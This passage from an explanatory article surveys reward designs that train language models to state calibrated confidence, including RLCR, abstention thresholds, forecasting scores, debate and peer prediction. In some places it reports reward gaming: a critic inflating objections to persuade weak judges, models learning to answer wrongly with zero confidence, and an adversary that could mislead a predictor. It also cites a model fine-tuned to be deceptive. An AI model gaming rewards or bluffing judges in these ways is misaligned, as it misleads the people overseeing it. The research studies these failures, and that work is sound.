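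Finally, the critic can get away with overstatement if nobody can answer it. A single critique gives the critic the last word, and the experiments with weak judges and unlimited length show that it will use inflated objections when they persuade the judge. This could matter even to developers who care only about the solver's answers, because the solver and the critic were the same model in the Gemini experiment. The researchers did not test whether that model bluffed more outside the debate.

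## Reward designs that pay for calibrated claims

A developer who wants a model to give the silt theory a 70% chance, rather than just blame the silt, needs something to score that number against. Some designs score it against a known correct answer, others score it against how events turn out, and a few try to score it without either.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, give an answer and then state its confidence s. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), sets the reward at

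z − (s − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (p − s)²

The model therefore does best by stating confidence p. Doing so gives an average reward of p², so the model should also choose its most probable answer. In the port example, blaming the silt with 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while blaming it with 100% confidence gives 0.40. Blaming the toll and stating its actual probability, 30%, gives 0.09.

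Neither term works alone. With only the Brier score, the model would do best to name a cause it knew to be false and state zero confidence. It would then receive no penalty, while an honest answer about the silt would receive an average penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score has a similar problem even when combined with the reward for being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn −0.07 on average, which is less than the zero a deliberately wrong answer would earn.

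The RLCR experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two different paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed in two thirds of cases, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The last column averages six tests on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
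| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA. A second model trained to spot the first one's mistakes did nearly as well, but the developer then has to run both. Prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty hardly helped; its expected calibration error was still 0.34.

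The method works less well on questions outside the training set. The model's ECE there is 0.21, which is half that of the untrained model but still large. When the model gave different answers to the same question over several attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Rewards that lean towards caution

A developer can choose other formulas, but some create the wrong incentives. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers any pair of rewards, f(s) for a right answer and g(s) for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. Honest confidence must earn the most on average, and a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, f(s) − g(s) never decreases as confidence rises, so the second condition holds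 at every confidence level if f(0) is at least as large as g(0).

RLCR just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn zero when the model states zero confidence. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer with zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. A model with less than a 50% chance of being right then earns more on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

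Tan and colleagues found that models learn to give up. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Being right only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Being right, with the Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Being right, with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
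| Being right, with the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Some of the models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user might prefer to a guess on a hard question. But on a set of advanced mathematics problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero, while a model rewarded only for correct answers solved 39% to 53% of the problems, depending on their difficulty.

Tan and colleagues arranged several of the formulas that pass the test from the overconfident end to the underconfident end. All except the plain reward for being right, which ignores confidence, give the highest expected reward for stating true confidence, but they differ in how much they penalise overstating or understating it. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. The formula at the underconfident end gives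 s, the stated confidence, for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. Stating 90% then lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, so a model that is unsure how reliable it is has reason to err on the low side. One formula near the overconfident end lowers the expected reward by less than 0.01 in either case, which gives the model little reason to correct its overconfidence.

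The trained models mostly followed this order. Those rewarded only for being right were the most overconfident, and those trained with more cautious formulas were less so. On the easiest group of advanced mathematics problems, the most cautious formula cut accuracy from 53% to 33%. That formula gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly, so the drop must come from how training proceeds in practice. Tan and colleagues also warn that a grader's mistakes can distort the confidence a model learns to state, as can happen with any score that relies on a fallible grader.

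### A stated price for mistakes

A developer can tell the model how confident it should be before answering, instead of asking it to state its confidence as a number. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question, along with the scoring rules. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

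At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. The average is +0.2 at 80%, zero at 75% and −0.2 at 70%, so a model that is 70% sure silt was to blame in the port example should say "I don't know". At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, and blaming the silt scores 0.4 on average. A threshold of zero is an ordinary exam, where any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know".

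RLCR is in effect this scheme applied at all thresholds at once. Suppose the points are rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and the model counts as answering whenever its confidence is above the threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the points over every threshold from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the RLCR reward.

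In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues later told already trained models how their answers would be scored. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. To make the incentives easier to follow, they offered partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for mistakes. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

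The study also shows how a leaderboard can discourage caution. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated threshold of 50%, the same method raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Training a model to follow stated thresholds has proved hard. Wu and colleagues tried it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but the model made about as many errors whatever the threshold. Another team, He and colleagues, blames GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division makes a penalty of 9 count no more than a penalty of 1. Their own rerun with GRPO failed in the same way, and removing the division fixed it. However, Wu and colleagues name PPO as their default algorithm,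 so the division may not explain the original failure.

With the division removed and the largest penalties scaled down as training went on, a four-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the threshold. Averaged over eight tests, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49% as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the 90% requested.

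The method depends on the model having some ability to detect its own errors. On a revised version of SimpleQA, a larger model answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined many questions, but its accuracy on the rest still fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the thresholds tested. That is only slightly less than the 37.5-point shortfall it would have had if its accuracy had stayed at 8.3%.

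Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few users state a threshold. Abstaining also discards information. If a reader asks about the port and sets a threshold of 75%, the model answers "I don't know", even though it could have told them that silt was more than twice as likely as the toll.

### Forecasts that later resolve

A developer can train a model on news reported up to a certain date, have it forecast the answers to questions that were settled soon afterwards, and score the forecasts against what happened. The score then doesn't depend on whether a judge finds the model's reasoning persuasive.

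Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about politics, business, sport and other news, and tested it on 965 more. They used GRPO without the division.

| Reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 |
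| Logarithmic score | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Spherical score | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Score that stresses low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Score that stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always predicting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The training roughly doubled the model's lead over that baseline.

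All five rules give the highest expected reward for honest forecasts, yet the models trained with them differed. The last rule scores forecasts of 5% and 1% almost the same, so it provides little training signal on most unlikely events. The differences between the other four are small. The researchers ran most of the comparisons only once. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the questions.

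Practical details can weaken a scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so Turtel and colleagues capped forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%. Ye and colleagues note that such a cap makes the rule no longer exactly proper, since a forecast of 0.1% gets the same score as anything lower. A developer must also decide how to score a missing forecast. One option in an earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), was a penalty of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. An honest forecast never gets a larger penalty than that on average, so a model cannot improve its expected score by leaving out a forecast.

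Past events are convenient for training, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the model may have already read about the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by having the model answer questions that are still open, then training it once the outcomes are known. Over eight consecutive days, the model's predictions generally became more accurate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough training passes over the same questions, perhaps because the model has memorised what happened.

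### When only the best forecaster wins

A proper scoring rule keeps forecasters honest if each is paid their own score, but it stops working if the organiser uses the scores only to pick a winner. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. One thinks an event is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first has the better score only if the event does not happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

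People do exploit this. In 2017, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, ran one on predicting college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give a strict incentive for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so many different forecasts must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters whose scores R lie between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

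1/n + (1/n) · (R_i − average score of the others)

A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so the best way to raise her chance of winning is to raise her own expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. If R is 1 minus the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

The organiser has to subtract the rivals' scores rather than divide by them. If each forecaster's chance of winning were her share of the total score, the divisor would depend on whether the event happened, and reporting her true belief would no longer be her best strategy. GRPO's division distorts forecasts for much the same reason.

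The lottery often fails to pick the best forecaster. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many events. It holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. But the events must be independent, and the forecasters must believe that they are, so a hundred questions about the same election would not qualify.

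A developer who tests many versions of a model on a few dozen events and keeps only the top scorer runs the same kind of contest, even if no model adjusts its predictions to win.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Some questions, such as why a medieval port declined, will never be settled the way an election is. For these, a developer might try using two models to keep each other's probabilities honest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate for this in 2025, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes and tests it.

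One model, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability. The prover then picks the sub-claim whose probability seems least accurate, splits it in turn, and continues until it reaches one simple enough for a trusted judge to check. The estimator loses reward for inaccurate probabilities, and the prover gains reward for finding them.

The design addresses a trick that can defeat ordinary debate. Suppose a dishonest prover gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. An opponent who has to attack a single step will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. An estimator can instead give each step a 99% chance of being true, and the prover cannot show that any of those estimates is badly wrong. If errors in the steps are independent, these estimates imply that the whole argument has only a 37%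 chance of being sound.

The same arithmetic shows why the theory needs a strong assumption. Raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%, so the guarantees apply only to arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences. They also require that true claims can be broken down into pieces the judge can check, that the judge is right about those pieces, and that the estimator learns to respond well to the prover. The method therefore needs ground truth about the pieces, but not about the main claim.

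Guan and Hou trained small Llama models as both prover and estimator on reading comprehension questions, with larger commercial models as the judge. Training did not reliably improve the estimator's calibration, and it hardly changed the prover. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample transcript, the estimator gave every sub-claim a probability near 50%, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

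Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, not to scale. But they list the small models and limited computing power among the study's limitations. In the main experiment, the prover was updated only once every five rounds for at most 100 rounds, so it had at most about 20 updates. They do not regard their result as refuting the theory, and it is too limited to do so.

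### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) trains a model to predict what a person will believe after reading all the arguments, instead of picking the winner of a debate. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching the person's final belief. An adversary adds arguments one at a time and earns a reward equal to how far each one moves the prediction. The process stops when the adversary can no longer move it.

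Suppose the predictor predicts that the person will end up 70% sure that silt ruined the port. The adversary could claim that a newly found letter proves the toll was to blame. If the predictor also predicts that a later argument will expose the letter as a forgery, the 70% figure will barely change, and the adversary will get almost no reward. A bold claim is therefore rewarded only if it can withstand later objections.

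This design works only if the person would reach a sensible view after hearing everything, and if the adversary is good enough to find the important objections. Each model must also optimize only its reward for the current step, because an adversary that planned ahead might mislead the predictor first and then get more reward by correcting it. The predictor is trained to predict a person's belief, not the truth, so it will reproduce any mistake that no argument can correct. Hubinger's post is a theoretical proposal with no experiments.

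### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction works without a judge. In the version Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), the system converts one respondent's answer into a forecast of another respondent's answer. It then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the first respondent according to how accurate that forecast was.

For example, suppose two models read different records of the port's trade. Before they read them, silt is 70% likely to be the cause, and each record has a 65% chance of pointing to the true cause. The chance that the second model's record points to the toll is 48% if the first model's record does, and 41% if the first model's record points to silt. A model rewarded for agreeing would always say silt, like Prendergast's yes-man. Under peer prediction, answering "toll" counts as forecasting a 48% chance that the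 other model will say "toll", and answering "silt" counts as forecasting a 41% chance. A model that has seen evidence for the toll therefore does best to report it, even though the other model will probably disagree.

The incentive is weak in this case because lying worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.006. The designer also has to know the percentages, and the models' errors must be unrelated, which is unlikely with two copies of the same model. Honesty is best only if the other model is honest too. For example, if both always say silt, neither gains by changing its answer.

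In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen used a form of peer prediction to train a language model that they had fine-tuned to be deceptive. The training restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost.

### Which claims a model makes, and which truths anyone checks

A scoring rule can lead a model to report its confidence honestly, but it does not ensure that the claim is worth making. If a model honestly reports a probability p that its claim is correct, its expected RLCR reward is p². Blaming the silt for the port's decline with 70% confidence has an expected reward of 0.49, while saying with 99% confidence that the port's trade fell has an expected reward of 0.98. A model that could choose its claims would therefore learn to state the obvious. Damani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions with a fixed answer.

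If the developer adds a bonus for surprising claims to prevent this, the model might raise the toll theory and state its actual confidence of 30%, which could be useful. But it could also write that the toll, not the silt, killed the port, and put "confidence: 30%" at the end. Both answers would get the same score because the score depends only on the number, but many readers would remember only the prose.

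Calibration training also covers only questions whose answers someone can check. Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is completely right or completely wrong. Turtel and colleagues dropped any question they could not resolve unambiguously. RLCR's larger errors on unfamiliar tests suggest that good calibration on checkable questions carries over only partly to others. A question about why a medieval port declined would not have been included in either set of training questions.
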